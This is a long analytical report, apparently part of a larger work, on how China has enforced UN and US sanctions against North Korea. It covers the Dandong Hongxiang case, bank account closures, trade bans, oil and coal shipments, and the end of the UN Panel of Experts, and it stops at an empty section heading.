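Ma was also one of 452 delegates who lost their seats in Liaoning's provincial congress in September 2016, after investigators found that delegates had bribed their way in. Membership carried little power, but it let business people mix with senior officials and make deals.

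Ma's expulsion was probably not part of her punishment for trading with North Korea, since the congress removed 452 delegates. The New York Times report suggests that the scandal may have been another sign that she had lost her political protection. If so, police in Liaoning would have found it easier to move against her in September than a year earlier, whether or not the Americans were involved. The scandal also raised the possibility of a bribery charge unrelated to North Korea, but it is not known whether the police looked into this as part of the DHID case.

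### Reports of a wider inquiry

Several news outlets reported that the investigation went well beyond DHID. Kyodo, the Japanese news agency, gave the most substantial account, which Eisenman (2016) summarizes in a digest in *China Reform Monitor*. According to this account, Beijing was investigating more than ten Chinese trading companies for violating UN sanctions and had detained ten customs officials and several others in charge of border security. Customs checks in Dandong had become stricter. The city's Communist Party chief, Sun Zhaolin, had moved to a post at Dalian Medical University, an odd transfer that, according to the digest, may have been a punishment.

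The digest was not carefully written. It attributes the announcement of the DHID inquiry to the Finance Ministry, while other reports name the police and the Foreign Ministry. Chinese records could confirm Sun's transfer, but its connection with DHID is a guess.

Daily NK's informants went further, describing some 30 people under investigation, seven of the company's ships impounded at the port of Donggang, and a coming reshuffle at the Dandong customs office. In a second Daily NK article, *China denies exit to N. Korean trading company representatives amid Hongxiang investigation*, a source said that China was stopping North Korean trade representatives from going home and had summoned Ma's suspected accomplices from other firms. The same source said that the authorities had learned of smuggling years earlier and had quietly approached Ma about it. If that is true, officials knew about the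 smuggling and chose to warn him, but the claim comes from one unnamed person.

Other claims from Daily NK's informants are open to doubt. One informant said that Ma had sold the North Korean military dozens of weapons-making tools at 10 million yuan each. Two dozen would have cost 240 million yuan, more than a third of the 633 million yuan in total sales that DHID reported for 2015. Smuggled goods might not appear in a company's accounts, but American prosecutors described no similar sales.

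Hong, also citing unnamed sources, reported the arrest of nearly ten representatives of Liaoning companies suspected of supporting North Korea. That is close to Kyodo's figure of more than ten firms, but the two reports may not be independent, since both could have come from the same talk among traders and diplomats in Beijing. Cheng Xiaohe, a North Korea specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, told The New York Times at the time that the case did not point to a sweeping inquiry into trade with the North.

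Chinese authorities probably did carry out some further questioning and detentions, because outlets in Japan and South Korea reported them within a few weeks of one another. None of these reports names an arrested customs officer or another Chinese company under investigation, and no resulting trial is publicly known. Myers later returned to the story, interviewing officials and diplomats and searching company registries, and still found rumours of mass arrests at customs but "few hard facts".

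### What became of the company

DHID's own business seems to have stopped, though the date is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times wrote that Chinese authorities closed its operations in 2016. Its headquarters, on the 16th floor of an office building across from Dandong's river promenade, apparently stayed in use for longer. Myers found it shut in the winter of 2017, with decorations for the Year of the Rooster still hanging at the entrance. That year began in late January 2017, four months after the police announced their inquiry, so a few staff may have stayed on after DHID stopped trading.

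Chinese authorities also froze Ma's shares in DHID, according to a government registry that Myers consulted. The freeze is the firmest evidence of official action after the notice itself, because it comes from a Chinese record rather than an informant. It would stop Ma from selling the company, but it did not close the rest of the group.

In August 2017, Los Angeles Times reporters found at least three related businesses still operating: a travel agency that took Chinese tourists to North Korea, a restaurant, and a cargo firm with about half a dozen staff. A transport subsidiary, a North Korean restaurant and a gallery of North Korean art were still operating when Myers visited Dandong months later. The subsidiary's office overlooked the bridge to North Korea, and the restaurant and gallery were both registered in Ma's name. The Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang had also operated until very recently,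 and its records still listed Ma as deputy chair. The hotel's restaurant closed only after reporters visited and asked questions.

The offshore companies are harder to trace. According to Myers, C4ADS reported in December 2017 that Ma's network had grown to 43 entities on four continents by the end of 2016. This suggests that nobody had systematically dissolved the companies, but it does not prove that they kept moving money after the charges, since a company can stay registered after it stops operating.

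A thorough sanctions case would have dealt with these businesses, particularly the hotel, which earned money for a North Korean partner. The authorities evidently closed the company Washington had named and left much of the rest of the group alone. They may have had a legal reason, since the UN did not forbid North Korean restaurants or tourism in 2016. But that would not explain why they froze Ma's shares in DHID while letting companies registered in her own name keep operating.

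When an American grand jury indicted DHID in July 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy* said that DHID "was" a Chinese company. The past tense suggests that prosecutors believed it had ceased business. It is not publicly known whether DHID went through bankruptcy or formally dissolved, or what happened to its files.

### What became of Ma and her colleagues

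China told the United Nations little about the case, as far as the Panel of Experts recorded. The Panel's 2017 report includes China's answers about several North Korean companies, such as a statement that officials had revoked a licence. For DHID, the report relies on American court papers and company registries, and records no answer from China. It notes that no member state had told the sanctions committee of any action under the asset freeze during the period it covers, so if China froze money belonging to KKBC in that period, it had not reported it to the committee.

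China's only substantial statement came in January 2018, when the State Council Information Office, the central government's press office, replied to questions from The New York Times. It said Ma and others were under investigation for "economic crimes", and that investigators had "not yet found evidence" that DHID, Ma and the others were "directly involved in North Korea's nuclear missile development activities".

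The statement is consistent with everything in the American complaint, though Myers reads it as a failure to find support for the charges. The charges concern payments, and none of them requires direct involvement in building missiles. The statement addresses what American officials had reportedly said in Beijing, and what the press had said since, but it doesn't mention the payments, the front companies or KKBC.

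The three colleagues, Zhou Jianshu, Hong Jinhua and Luo Chuanxu, may have fared better than Ma. The authorities froze their shares too but later unfroze them, and Myers infers that the three no longer faced criminal charges in China. This is plausible, though the government still spoke of "others" under investigation without naming them.

The Los Angeles Times wrote that Ma had "disappeared" by August 2017. That could mean she was in custody, since people in China can be held for a long time without any public announcement, or that the police had told her to keep quiet.

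The American case went ahead without her. The most serious charges in the 2019 indictment carry up to 20 years in prison. A Justice Department spokesman said the four were not in American custody and were believed to live in China, the Taipei Times reported. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so a trial is unlikely unless they travel abroad. The department's 2016 and 2019 announcements don't mention the Chinese inquiry or credit Chinese investigators with any help.

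There is no public record of a Chinese charge, trial, verdict or release for any of the four. China does not publish every judgment, so a court may have convicted Ma without foreigners hearing of it. Police may also have released her quietly, or never closed the case. Her three colleagues were most likely released quietly, given the return of the shares, but there is no similar public evidence about Ma.

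## When else has Beijing acted against North Korea's partners and offices in China?

The DHID inquiry was unusual because Chinese police publicly said they were investigating a particular Chinese company for crimes. China's other measures against North Korean business have mostly been general orders carrying out UN resolutions, or decisions by banks that need access to dollars. These measures can cost North Korea far more than a prosecution would, but they don't send anyone to prison. Ministries publish their orders on trade and company closures, while most reports about the banks rely on branch staff and unnamed sources.

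### Macau's freeze, 2005 to 2007

In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of handling transfers worth millions of dollars for a North Korean front company suspected of crime. The Treasury acted under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets it cut foreign banks off from American ones. Macau is Chinese territory with its own government and laws. American Banker reports that Macau's authorities voluntarily froze about $25 million in 52 dollar-denominated accounts that month at the Treasury's request. The Los Angeles Times' *No more gambling on North Korea* dates the freeze to February 2006. Both dates are months before Resolution 1718, so Macau was responding to American pressure rather than carrying out that resolution.

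The US Treasury completed its own measure on 14 March 2007, a rule barring American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia (*Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta*, 2007). But Washington also wanted progress in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and it later acknowledged that the frozen money had been a bargaining chip. In Beijing, the Treasury official Daniel Glaser announced a plan to move the money to an account held by North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank at Bank of China. North Korea promised to use it for humanitarian and educational purposes, according to the Treasury's *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds Frozen*.

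By 10 April the plan had changed. Macau was ready to unblock all the accounts, and the United States supported this, according to the *Statement on North Korean-Related Funds Frozen at Banco Delta Asia* (2007). If Macau released the money promptly, the freeze lasted 14 to 19 months, depending on when it began.

Macau's freeze is weak evidence about Beijing, because Glaser said the decision belonged to Macau and the public statements do not show what the central government told Macau to do. The case matters more for its effect on banks. Without a UN order or a trial, a Chinese territory had frozen North Korean money after the United States threatened a single bank, and Glaser warned other banks to take notice.

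### Bank of China closes an account, 2013

North Korea carried out its third nuclear test in February 2013. In March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2094, and the United States sanctioned the Foreign Trade Bank, North Korea's main foreign-exchange bank, as the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Bank and Official Linked to North Korean Weapons* records. On 7 May Bank of China said in a one-sentence statement that it had notified the Foreign Trade Bank that its account was closed and had stopped handling its transfers. A spokeswoman said the account had closed by the end of April but would not say whether the bank had frozen the money or returned it, according to a New York Times report excerpted in North Korean Economy Watch's *Chinese Banks cut ties with DPRK Foreign Trade Bank*. A report carried by VOA called this the first significant step against North Korea that a Chinese entity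 had publicly announced under the international pressure of that time.

Bank of China gave no reason. Ruan Zongze, a former Chinese diplomat, said China was responding to the UN resolution, not to American pressure. His explanation is hard to accept in full, because Washington had singled out the Foreign Trade Bank only weeks earlier and Bank of China had a large foreign-currency business to protect.

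Bank of China may not have decided alone, however. Unnamed sources told the Asahi Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, that China's four largest state-owned commercial banks had all suspended transfers to North Korea on a direct instruction from a government agency. If the sources were right, the suspension was government policy as well as a way for the bank to protect itself. The motives are compatible because the Chinese state owns most of Bank of China and would share the losses if the bank were cut off from dollars.

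The measure had gaps from the start. A smaller bank in the north-east told the Financial Times that it was still handling large cross-border transfers. A diplomat in Beijing said that traders settled much of their business in cash or by barter. Aid groups had more trouble. The German charity Welthungerhilfe routed €500,000 through accounts in China to pay for supplies, and its staff carried cash into North Korea. North Korea began opening Chinese accounts in the names of individuals, according to a later Daily NK report.

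### The bank office in Dandong, 2016

In February 2016, a month after the fourth nuclear test, the South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that Chinese banks near the border had started freezing North Korean accounts (Macau Daily Times' *Chinese banks freeze North Korean accounts* (2016)). In March, Resolution 2270 required countries to close the offices of listed North Korean entities and expel their representatives (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China and North Korea*). This requirement clearly applied to KKBC's Dandong office.

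The JoongAng Daily reported an inquiry into the office, which it said was on the 13th floor of a building that the Hongxiang Group occupied. It also said that three of Ma's siblings were under investigation. China's Foreign Ministry and bank regulator did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the reported inquiry, according to Macau Daily Times' *Beijing investigating North Korean bank, report says* (2016).

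If the address was right, officials could have found KKBC by visiting its office, without bank records or foreign intelligence. Political reluctance might explain the delay of several months, as might poor coordination between the ministry that received the UN list and the city authorities in Dandong, but weak capacity would not. The reported inquiry has no known public result, so it is a weak example of enforcement.

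China later told the UN that it had taken measures to close sanctioned entities' representative offices in China. It said this in a November 2017 report, the Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations' *中国执行安理会第 2371(2017)号决议报告* (2017), and repeated it in December and the following March. None of the three reports names an office, so it is unclear whether KKBC's was among them.

### Banks turn North Koreans away, 2017

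Chinese banks began restricting North Korean customers well before any known document from Beijing told them to. Bank of China's Dandong branch stopped opening accounts for North Koreans at the end of 2016, and existing customers could no longer deposit or withdraw money, a teller told Tham (2017), in *China's big banks halt services for North Koreans, tellers say*. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) stopped opening accounts for them on 16 July 2017, according to someone on its customer hotline. China Construction Bank banned all North Korean business on 28 August, according to a teller in Liaoning. Staff at other branches said they had received instructions as early as January, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in North Korean Economy Watch's *China closes more RMB bank accounts linked to North Korea*.

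These measures began before the sixth nuclear test on 3 September and Resolution 2375 on 11 September, so neither can explain their timing. American pressure fits the dates better. In June FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, accused the Bank of Dandong of laundering money for North Korea. In July American officials were considering sanctions on small Chinese banks. In September FinCEN (2017) told financial institutions that the North Korean parties the Treasury had just listed kept their accounts mainly at major Chinese banks.

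According to ICBC's hotline, the bank had also stopped opening accounts for Iranians on the same day. Iran had nothing to do with North Korea's nuclear tests, but Iranians were also risky customers under American sanctions, so the bank may have been acting out of concern about those sanctions.

The central bank reportedly turned these separate measures into a national instruction on 18 September. It told banks to stop serving new North Korean customers and wind down loans to existing ones, according to a Reuters report summarised in the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-North Korea*. It cited UN sanctions and also warned banks about economic losses and damage to their reputation. Days later, President Trump said the central bank had ordered banks to stop doing business with North Korea immediately. The American law firm Gibson Dunn (2017) told its clients that China's Foreign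 Ministry denied going that far. The reported instruction was narrower than Trump's description.

No official text seems to be public. In *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime*, Niu (2024) looked for Chinese documents behind each type of UN sanction and found none for financial sanctions. China's reports attribute those only to "the Chinese Government" or "the competent Chinese authorities". It is also hard to say how long the limits lasted, because officials could relax an unpublished instruction informally.

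In September 2017 traders already knew how to get round the limits. One in Dandong said he always used Chinese citizens living in North Korea as intermediaries, and the banks had no reason to freeze their accounts. Two Chinese business people with companies in North Korea made all their payments in yuan banknotes. A senior Bank of China banker told Tham that the rules would work only as well as the bank's checks on its customers, and that "there will always be holes". The limits would have inconvenienced a North Korean factory manager sending wages home, but they would not have stopped DHID, which held its accounts in its own name and those of its front companies.

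### The order to close North Korean firms

On 25 August 2017, China's Ministry of Commerce banned new joint ventures with North Koreans and further investment in existing ones. After Resolution 2375, the *MOFCOM and SAIC Announcement on Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution* (2017), which the ministry issued jointly with the company registrar on 28 September, ordered all North Korean firms and joint ventures in China to close within 120 days of the resolution. Chinese companies' joint ventures with North Koreans abroad had to close too. Provincial authorities were to supervise the closures, and the UN sanctions committee could exempt projects case by case, especially non-commercial infrastructure.

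Niu found that after a UN vote, China's Foreign Ministry usually sent a circular to ministries and provinces within two working days, and that trade orders followed within days or weeks. Lists of banned dual-use goods took two to eight months, perhaps because several agencies had to agree on them.

It is unclear how many firms closed. China's report to the sanctions committee, *Report of China on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2375 (2017)* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2017), describes the order but does not count or name any firms. It is dated 12 December, four weeks before the deadline, so it could not have given a final count.

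At least one firm, Peifu Electronic Technology, lost its licence. The Beijing company, which made fingerprint-recognition systems, had not cancelled its registration by the deadline of 9 January 2018. The Beijing registrar inspected the premises, sent a hearing notice on 16 January and revoked the licence on 22 January, citing Resolution 2375. Catherine Dill, a researcher on weapons proliferation, found the decision while studying North Korean IT networks and published a translation in *A Note on China's Implementation of UNSCR 2375* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018).

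Dill had not seen such a notice before and thought there were probably others. By 16 May, however, the company's records and the decision had disappeared from the registrar's website. China may therefore have enforced the order more widely than outsiders can now confirm. But the penalty was limited. The registrar punished the company for failing to deregister, and the decision mentions no fine, no seizure of software or equipment, and no action against the company's legal representative.

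The order also covered DHID's joint venture in Shenyang, the Chilbosan Hotel, which stayed open for more than a year after the police notice. The January deadline is a more likely reason for its closure than the criminal inquiry. If so, a general order closed a business in Ma's group that the investigation had left open.

### What happened to trade

The 2017 trade bans had the largest measurable effect of any action in this history. China stopped processing imports of North Korean coal, iron, lead and seafood on 5 September and banned textiles later that month. In January 2018 it added machinery, wood and some farm products, according to the *Report of China on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2397 (2017)* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2018).

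Trade between China and North Korea fell 51.2% in 2018, to $2.43 billion. China's imports from North Korea fell 87.7%, to $213 million, according to Reuters' *China's trade with North Korea falls 51 percent in 2018*. These figures imply total trade of about $5.0 billion in 2017, including about $1.7 billion of imports. Trade had already fallen 10.5% in 2017, according to Liu in the South China Morning Post. The 2016 total was therefore probably about $5.6 billion.

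North Korea therefore sold China about $1.5 billion less in 2018 than the year before, roughly sixty times the amount frozen in Macau. NK News' *North Korean exports to China plummeted in 2018* reported that sales were the lowest since records began in 2001. The Korea Economic Institute's *UN Sanctions Continue to Devastate North Korean Trade* cited the figures as evidence of "tough adherence" to the sanctions. But the figures come from the Chinese government and leave out smuggling.

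Diplomacy resumed in 2018, and Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un met several times. Declared imports stayed low, which suggests that Beijing did not quietly drop the bans in return. According to the Reuters figures, imports were about $21 million in December 2018, slightly above that year's monthly average of $18 million but far below the 2017 average of about $144 million. In early 2019, Asiapress (2019) reported tighter Chinese customs inspections and a crackdown on smuggling. It also cited a 20% fall in North Korean exports to China in the first quarter, to $69 million, but this is weaker evidence of tightening because the total was still above the 2018 quarterly average of about $53 million.

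Trade between China and North Korea has since recovered, though officially not in the banned goods. It reached $2.79 billion in 2019, slumped when North Korea closed its border during the pandemic, and was back to $2.74 billion in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 it was $2.53 billion, including nearly $2 billion in Chinese exports, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). North Korea's exports to all countries were $469 million in 2025, about a quarter of the 2017 figure of $1.77 billion, according to The Korea Times (2026). Its main official exports to China are now wigs, false beards, eyelashes and minerals.

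Enforcement eased more clearly in areas that customs statistics do not cover. Niu describes growing allegations that China ignored smuggling near its coast and in its ports. The UN sanctions committee, which includes China, has failed to agree on adding any company to its list since 2018. China had earlier been fairly cooperative with the Panel of Experts, answering 15 of the 19 requests recorded in the Panel's reports of 2014 to 2016, while the United States answered 2 of 7. China later pressed the Panel to remove embarrassing findings, and in March 2024 it abstained when Russia vetoed the Panel's renewal.

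### Workers and agents since 2019

China also issued a general order that North Korean workers' permits could not run beyond 22 December 2019, the date China reported to the UN under Resolution 2397. China officially denies that any North Korean labourers remain.

There is good evidence that many North Korean workers stayed. The Outlaw Ocean Project, a journalism organisation, identified 15 seafood plants that appear to have used more than a thousand of them since 2017. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China says that companies in Dandong and other Liaoning cities still employ North Koreans and are reportedly hiring more.

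Chinese authorities have removed some of these workers, according to unnamed sources quoted by the JoongAng Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper. They have restricted long-term visas and opened an office in Dandong to send undocumented workers home, apparently out of irritation at North Korea's part in Russia's war on Ukraine (The Korea Daily's *China moves to deport North Korean workers as displeasure grows*). In another case, the authorities expelled all the North Koreans at a factory after one of them went around Dandong without permission (The Korea Daily's *China expels North Korean workers despite signs of improving relations*). According to the same report, workers must notify local police before leaving their workplace or dormitory. If that is true, police track people who are officially not in the country, and the authorities expelled this group for breaking local rules rather than for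 working in breach of UN sanctions.

*Chinese Public Security, One-on-One Repatriation of Defectors*, an article in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, cites an anonymous source who said that most inmates of a prison in Jilin province holding 475 people had North Korean passports. The source said many were labourers or IT staff whom Pyongyang had sent abroad and China had arrested for cyberattacks, drug trafficking and smuggling. This would mean that China has jailed a number of North Korean hackers without announcing it, but one anonymous source is not enough to establish that without court records or accounts from former inmates.

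A reported arrest in Shenyang in April 2025 has slightly better support. Yonhap reported that Chinese authorities had detained a North Korean IT specialist, apparently linked to North Korea's main missile development agency, for stealing drone secrets. Pyongyang reportedly recalled IT staff from China in response. Asia Times noted that several Chinese websites had repeated the story and that censors would probably have removed it if Beijing objected, though this is not official confirmation. Even if the report is accurate, the alleged crime was stealing technology in China, which harms Chinese interests more directly than evading sanctions or stealing from foreigners.

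The recall, if it happened, did not last. Daily NK's source described an unusually large group of IT workers arriving in Dandong shortly before Kim visited Beijing in September 2025. In October, groups of 40 to 50 new workers reached seafood plants in Dandong and nearby Donggang, according to another Daily NK report cited by The Insider (2025). Both accounts come from anonymous informants. But a report on North Korean cyber activity published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists members of one IT team who moved from Laos to China. Their managers therefore probably did not expect Chinese police to interfere much.

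## Which accused facilitators has Beijing left alone?

American officials and UN investigators have accused many other people and firms in China of serving North Korea. They include the Bank of Dandong, a trading company called Mingzheng, and brokers of stolen cryptocurrency whom American prosecutors have charged. China is not publicly known to have prosecuted anyone in the cases that follow, but it may have punished some of the accused in secret. What the accused did afterwards, and how Chinese diplomats answered UN investigators' questions about particular ships and companies, are better evidence of whether China acted.

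An American accusation does not prove guilt, and Washington sometimes lifts sanctions without explanation. In October 2026 the US Treasury removed two Chinese animation businesses, Moxing Cartoon and Shanghai Hongman Cartoon and Animation Design Studio, and a Chinese national, Lu Hezheng, from its North Korea sanctions list. It gave no public reason, according to *US lifts sanctions on Chinese animation studios linked to North Korean schemes* (Reddy, 2026). They may have stopped the work the Treasury objected to, or shown that the listing was a mistake.

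### Missile launchers sold as logging trucks

In April 2012, North Korea paraded missiles through Pyongyang on sixteen-wheel vehicles built to carry, raise and launch them. Hubei Sanjiang Space Wanshan Special Vehicle, a company wholly owned by the Chinese state, supplied the vehicles. Rim Mok General Trading, an affiliate of North Korea's forestry ministry, had signed the contract to buy them, and they were worth about $4.9 million, according to Daily NK's *UN Accuses North Korea of Lumber Lies*. Washington Free Beacon's *China Sold Trucks Used With North Korean Missiles* dates the sale to 2011 and says the vehicles became part of the KN-08, North Korea's first road-mobile intercontinental missile.

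DHID's known link to weapons was indirect, through a bank and that bank's other customers. In this case, a Chinese state company supplied part of a missile system when a UN ban on arms sales to North Korea had been in force for about five years. The case therefore concerned China's own obligations as well as American law.

Chinese officials told the UN that the company had sold six vehicles as "lumber transporters". The Panel of Experts put most of the blame on North Korea. In June 2013 it judged it most likely that North Korea had deliberately broken an official guarantee about how it would use the trucks and converted them into launchers, according to The Washington Times (2013).

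Analysts cited by the Washington Free Beacon thought the vehicles were too wide for logging roads. The manufacturer belongs to China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state group that makes missiles, so its engineers would have known that such a chassis could carry one. Some analysts told The Washington Times that the sale was typical of covert Chinese arms proliferation, but the public evidence supports carelessness better than conspiracy. Carelessness alone would have justified an inquiry into who approved the export. If there was one, its result is not public, and because the state owns the company, it could have disciplined the managers without a trial.

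North Korea later used other Chinese trucks for the same purpose. The Panel found that the vehicles hauling submarine-launched missiles through Pyongyang on 15 April 2017 were Howo trucks made by the Chinese company Sinotruk, according to Shephard Media's *UN reports on North Korea challenges*. Similar trucks had appeared at a parade in October 2015. But Howo trucks are ordinary commercial vehicles that North Korea could have bought from a dealer or second-hand, so their appearance is weak evidence against Sinotruk.

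### Dandong Zhicheng and Chi Yupeng

Dandong Zhicheng Metallic Material resembles DHID more closely. It was also a Dandong company in the coal trade, and American prosecutors allege that it used a front company and paid a sanctioned North Korean bank's network. In August 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned the company and its majority shareholder, Chi Yupeng. The Justice Department sued the same month to seize money, alleging that the company and Chi had laundered funds for North Korea.

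Sayari, a corporate-data firm that traced Dandong Zhicheng through Chinese registries, writes that the Treasury acted because the company had exported coal to North Korea. This is probably a mistake, since the coal normally went from North Korea to China.

Prosecutors later described Ruizhi Resources as a front company for Dandong Zhicheng. They allege that in 2016 the two companies sent more than $1 million to an offshore branch of Liaoning Yuzheng International Trading, a Chinese front for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank.

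Liaoning police are not known to have issued a notice about Dandong Zhicheng like the one about DHID, and Chi stayed in business. In 2020 Chinese records still listed him as Dandong Zhicheng's majority shareholder. He also held 85% of two other active Dandong companies, Dandong Honesty Trading and Dandong Sincerity New Energy. Between 2015 and 2017, Dandong Sincerity exported $5.7 million of goods to North Korea under customs codes covering chemicals, plastics and petroleum.

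After the Treasury sanctioned Chi, Dandong Sincerity shipped more than $500,000 of chemicals and plastics to India, the Netherlands, Georgia, South Korea, Vietnam and Indonesia. Buyers would not have found the company by searching the sanctions list, but the Treasury's rules also block unlisted companies in which a sanctioned person holds a majority stake.

The exports are better evidence than the shareholdings that Beijing left Chi alone. If Chinese authorities had frozen Chi's shares, as they froze Ma Xiaohong's, the registry would still have named him as the owner. But his company probably could not have kept shipping goods to six countries if police had closed his businesses or seized their accounts. Sayari reports no shipments from Dandong Sincerity to North Korea after August 2017. Chi may have stopped that trade because an official told him to, or because the UN bans of late 2017 left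 him with less to sell.

It is less clear that Chi broke a rule China was bound to enforce. The UN began limiting North Korean coal exports only in March 2016, and the 2013 sanctions on the Foreign Trade Bank were American. On the public evidence, Beijing could treat most of Chi's conduct as an offence under American law only, and it had already objected to long-arm jurisdiction in the DHID case. Still, comparing the two cases weakens one possible explanation of the DHID inquiry, that Chinese police act whenever Washington publicly accuses a Dandong coal trader of laundering money.

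### The Foreign Trade Bank's fronts

On 28 May 2020 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of 28 North Koreans and five Chinese nationals. Prosecutors accused them of laundering $2.5 billion through about 250 front companies and secret branches of the Foreign Trade Bank, according to Baek's *US Indicts 33 North Korean and Chinese Officials in Mass Charges*. The case was the largest American prosecution for breaking sanctions on North Korea. The sum is more than twenty times the $110 million that DHID moved through American correspondent banks from 2011 to 2014, though the alleged payments ran longer, from 2013 to 2020.

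The accused include two former presidents and two former vice-presidents of the bank. Prosecutors say it had secret branches in Beijing, Shenyang, Moscow and other places, including Thailand, Libya and Kuwait. As in the DHID case, the front companies allegedly gave a sanctioned bank access to the American financial system.

The indictment alleges that Hong Kong Vast International Trade, a front for the Beijing branch, wired about $14 million through a Chinese bank in 2015. According to Sayari, $248,000 of that went to a front for KKBC. So DHID was not the only company in China alleged to have helped KKBC with payments.

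The branches matter more than the payments in judging China's response. If the offices in Beijing and Shenyang stayed open after the UN's May 2016 deadline for closing such branches, they broke a UN rule on Chinese soil, whether or not the dollar payments broke American law. Chinese police may not have known about the offices at first, since the bank was hiding them, but they could hardly have been unaware of them once prosecutors had published the cities and the names of staff.

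None of the five Chinese defendants is known to have faced charges in China. Baek thought there was practically no chance that most of the 33 defendants would be extradited to the United States. The Treasury had already sanctioned most of them, so the indictment changed little for anyone who stayed in China or North Korea, except to make foreign travel riskier.

Sayari looked into some of the front companies' directors. China Unitech Industry left the Hong Kong register in 2016, but its director, Nan Xianhao, was still the director and only shareholder of another Hong Kong company, Heng Xin Cheng International. Hong Kong Vast dissolved in 2017. Its director, Che Haofan, had given an address in Yanji, a city in Jilin province, and someone of the same name owned a trading company there, Yanbian Daming. Sayari thinks they are probably the same person because the name is uncommon.

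These findings show that people who ran alleged fronts could go on running other companies. They are not evidence that the other companies worked for North Korea, and Sayari does not identify either director as a defendant. A front company costs little to register, so closing one achieves little if its director can open another. Some directors only lend their names, however, and a prosecutor might reasonably leave them alone.

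### China's answers on oil, coal and research

The UN Panel of Experts put questions directly to the Chinese government and published many of the answers. The most revealing answers concern oil. Resolution 2397 of December 2017 lets North Korea import up to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year if the supplying country reports each shipment to the Security Council's sanctions committee.

The United States calculated that North Korea had passed the 2019 limit many times over by the end of October. The United Nations recorded in March 2020 that China and Russia had asked for more conclusive evidence. That July, 43 countries sent the committee satellite images and data on 56 tanker deliveries between January and May 2020. They did not know how full the tankers were, so their estimate of the total ran from nearly 600,000 barrels if the ships were a third full to more than 1.6 million if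 they were 90% full.

According to the UN Panel of Experts (2020), China replied that the conclusion rested only on "assumptions and estimates" and that saying North Korea had exceeded the limit was "neither scientific nor prudent". The United States called the same images robust.

The total was an estimate, as China said, but the deliveries would have stayed within the annual limit only if the tankers arrived less than about 28% full on average. Ships that hid their movements to reach North Korea are very unlikely to have made dozens of voyages carrying so little.

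China and Russia also objected to how the 43 countries had converted tonnes into barrels, because the committee had never agreed on a rate. The Panel had asked the committee to adopt one. China sits on the committee, so its objection relied on the lack of a rate that it could have helped to set.

China's answer had a more basic weakness, because the Panel read the resolution as making any shipment not reported to the committee illegal, even if North Korea was far below the limit. None of the 56 deliveries appears to have been reported, so on that reading all of them broke the rules. Two of the Panel's own experts thought this stretched the resolution too far.

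China answered questions about individual ships differently. The tanker *New Konk* delivered fuel to the North Korean port of Nampo at least six times in those five months. Its owner was a Hong Kong-registered company, and a Chinese national with an address in Yunnan province had served as the company's director. The Panel asked China about the director and the deliveries, and China replied that its investigations were not yet complete. No result is publicly known, but the reply suggests that Chinese officials at least opened a file, so Beijing has not necessarily ignored everyone it hasn't prosecuted.

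Cambodia, with far fewer resources than China, went further with another tanker, the *Courageous*, whose owner had a registered address in the Chinese port of Xiamen. Cambodian authorities detained the ship in February 2020 for flying a Cambodian flag without permission, and told the Panel that it had delivered fuel directly to Nampo.

China said its universities had no prohibited exchanges or joint studies with North Korea, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2021). The Panel had found 11 papers from 2019 that Chinese universities and North Korean institutions had published jointly. It was worried about work on composite structures and vibration, which has industrial uses but also matters in designing missiles and nuclear equipment. China defended "sister college" ties as traditional friendship and cultural and educational exchange. Because the papers were public, the dispute was over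 what the UN rules forbid rather than what the researchers had done.

China was at least answering the Panel, when by 2021 more than half of the Panel's requests to governments and others were going unanswered. But answering had few consequences for Beijing, because the Panel could only publish the replies.

The evidence on coal is more recent. In May 2025 James Byrne, who runs the Open Source Centre, a British research group, told the UN Security Council that since October 2024 his team had tracked six foreign-flagged ships carrying North Korean coal and iron ore to ports abroad, including in China (*9912th meeting*, 2025). Satellite photographs showed ships loading in North Korea while their tracking signals were off or placed them in another country.

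The American delegate said this showed Chinese authorities "looking the other way" while Chinese companies imported the cargo. The photographs are good evidence of where the ships loaded but weaker evidence of what Chinese officials knew. A port officer who saw a false track and false papers might have believed the coal came from somewhere else. That excuse became much weaker after Byrne named the ships in front of China's delegation.

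The traffic seems to have grown since. In June 2026 a human rights group in Seoul, working with the British research group Data Desk, reported that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded through a shipping network in China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026).

### What ended with the Panel

The Panel of Experts closed on 30 April 2024, after nearly fifteen years, because Russia had vetoed its renewal. The sanctions and the Security Council committee that oversees them remained in place. But the committee had relied on the Panel to collect evidence, question governments, recommend names for the sanctions list and write two reports a year.

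Losing the Panel's published correspondence hurts outside scrutiny of China's conduct most. The Panel wrote to Beijing in the UN's name about particular ships and companies, and outsiders could read both the evidence and the reply. Its footnotes also recorded disagreements among its experts. Without those exchanges, nobody outside government would know that China had claimed to be investigating the *New Konk*'s director.

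The committee has not filled the gap. At the end of July 2026 it apparently still had no chair for the year, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN to replace the Panel. The members are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. In its first report, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2025, the team said that the Panel's end had left the world without an effective international way to monitor violations.

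The MSMT can use its members' intelligence and does not need Russian or Chinese consent to publish. But it has no UN mandate, and its members are the United States and American allies. China can dismiss its findings as a rival camp's accusations, which was harder to do with a body that China had voted to create.

### What the successor has reported about China

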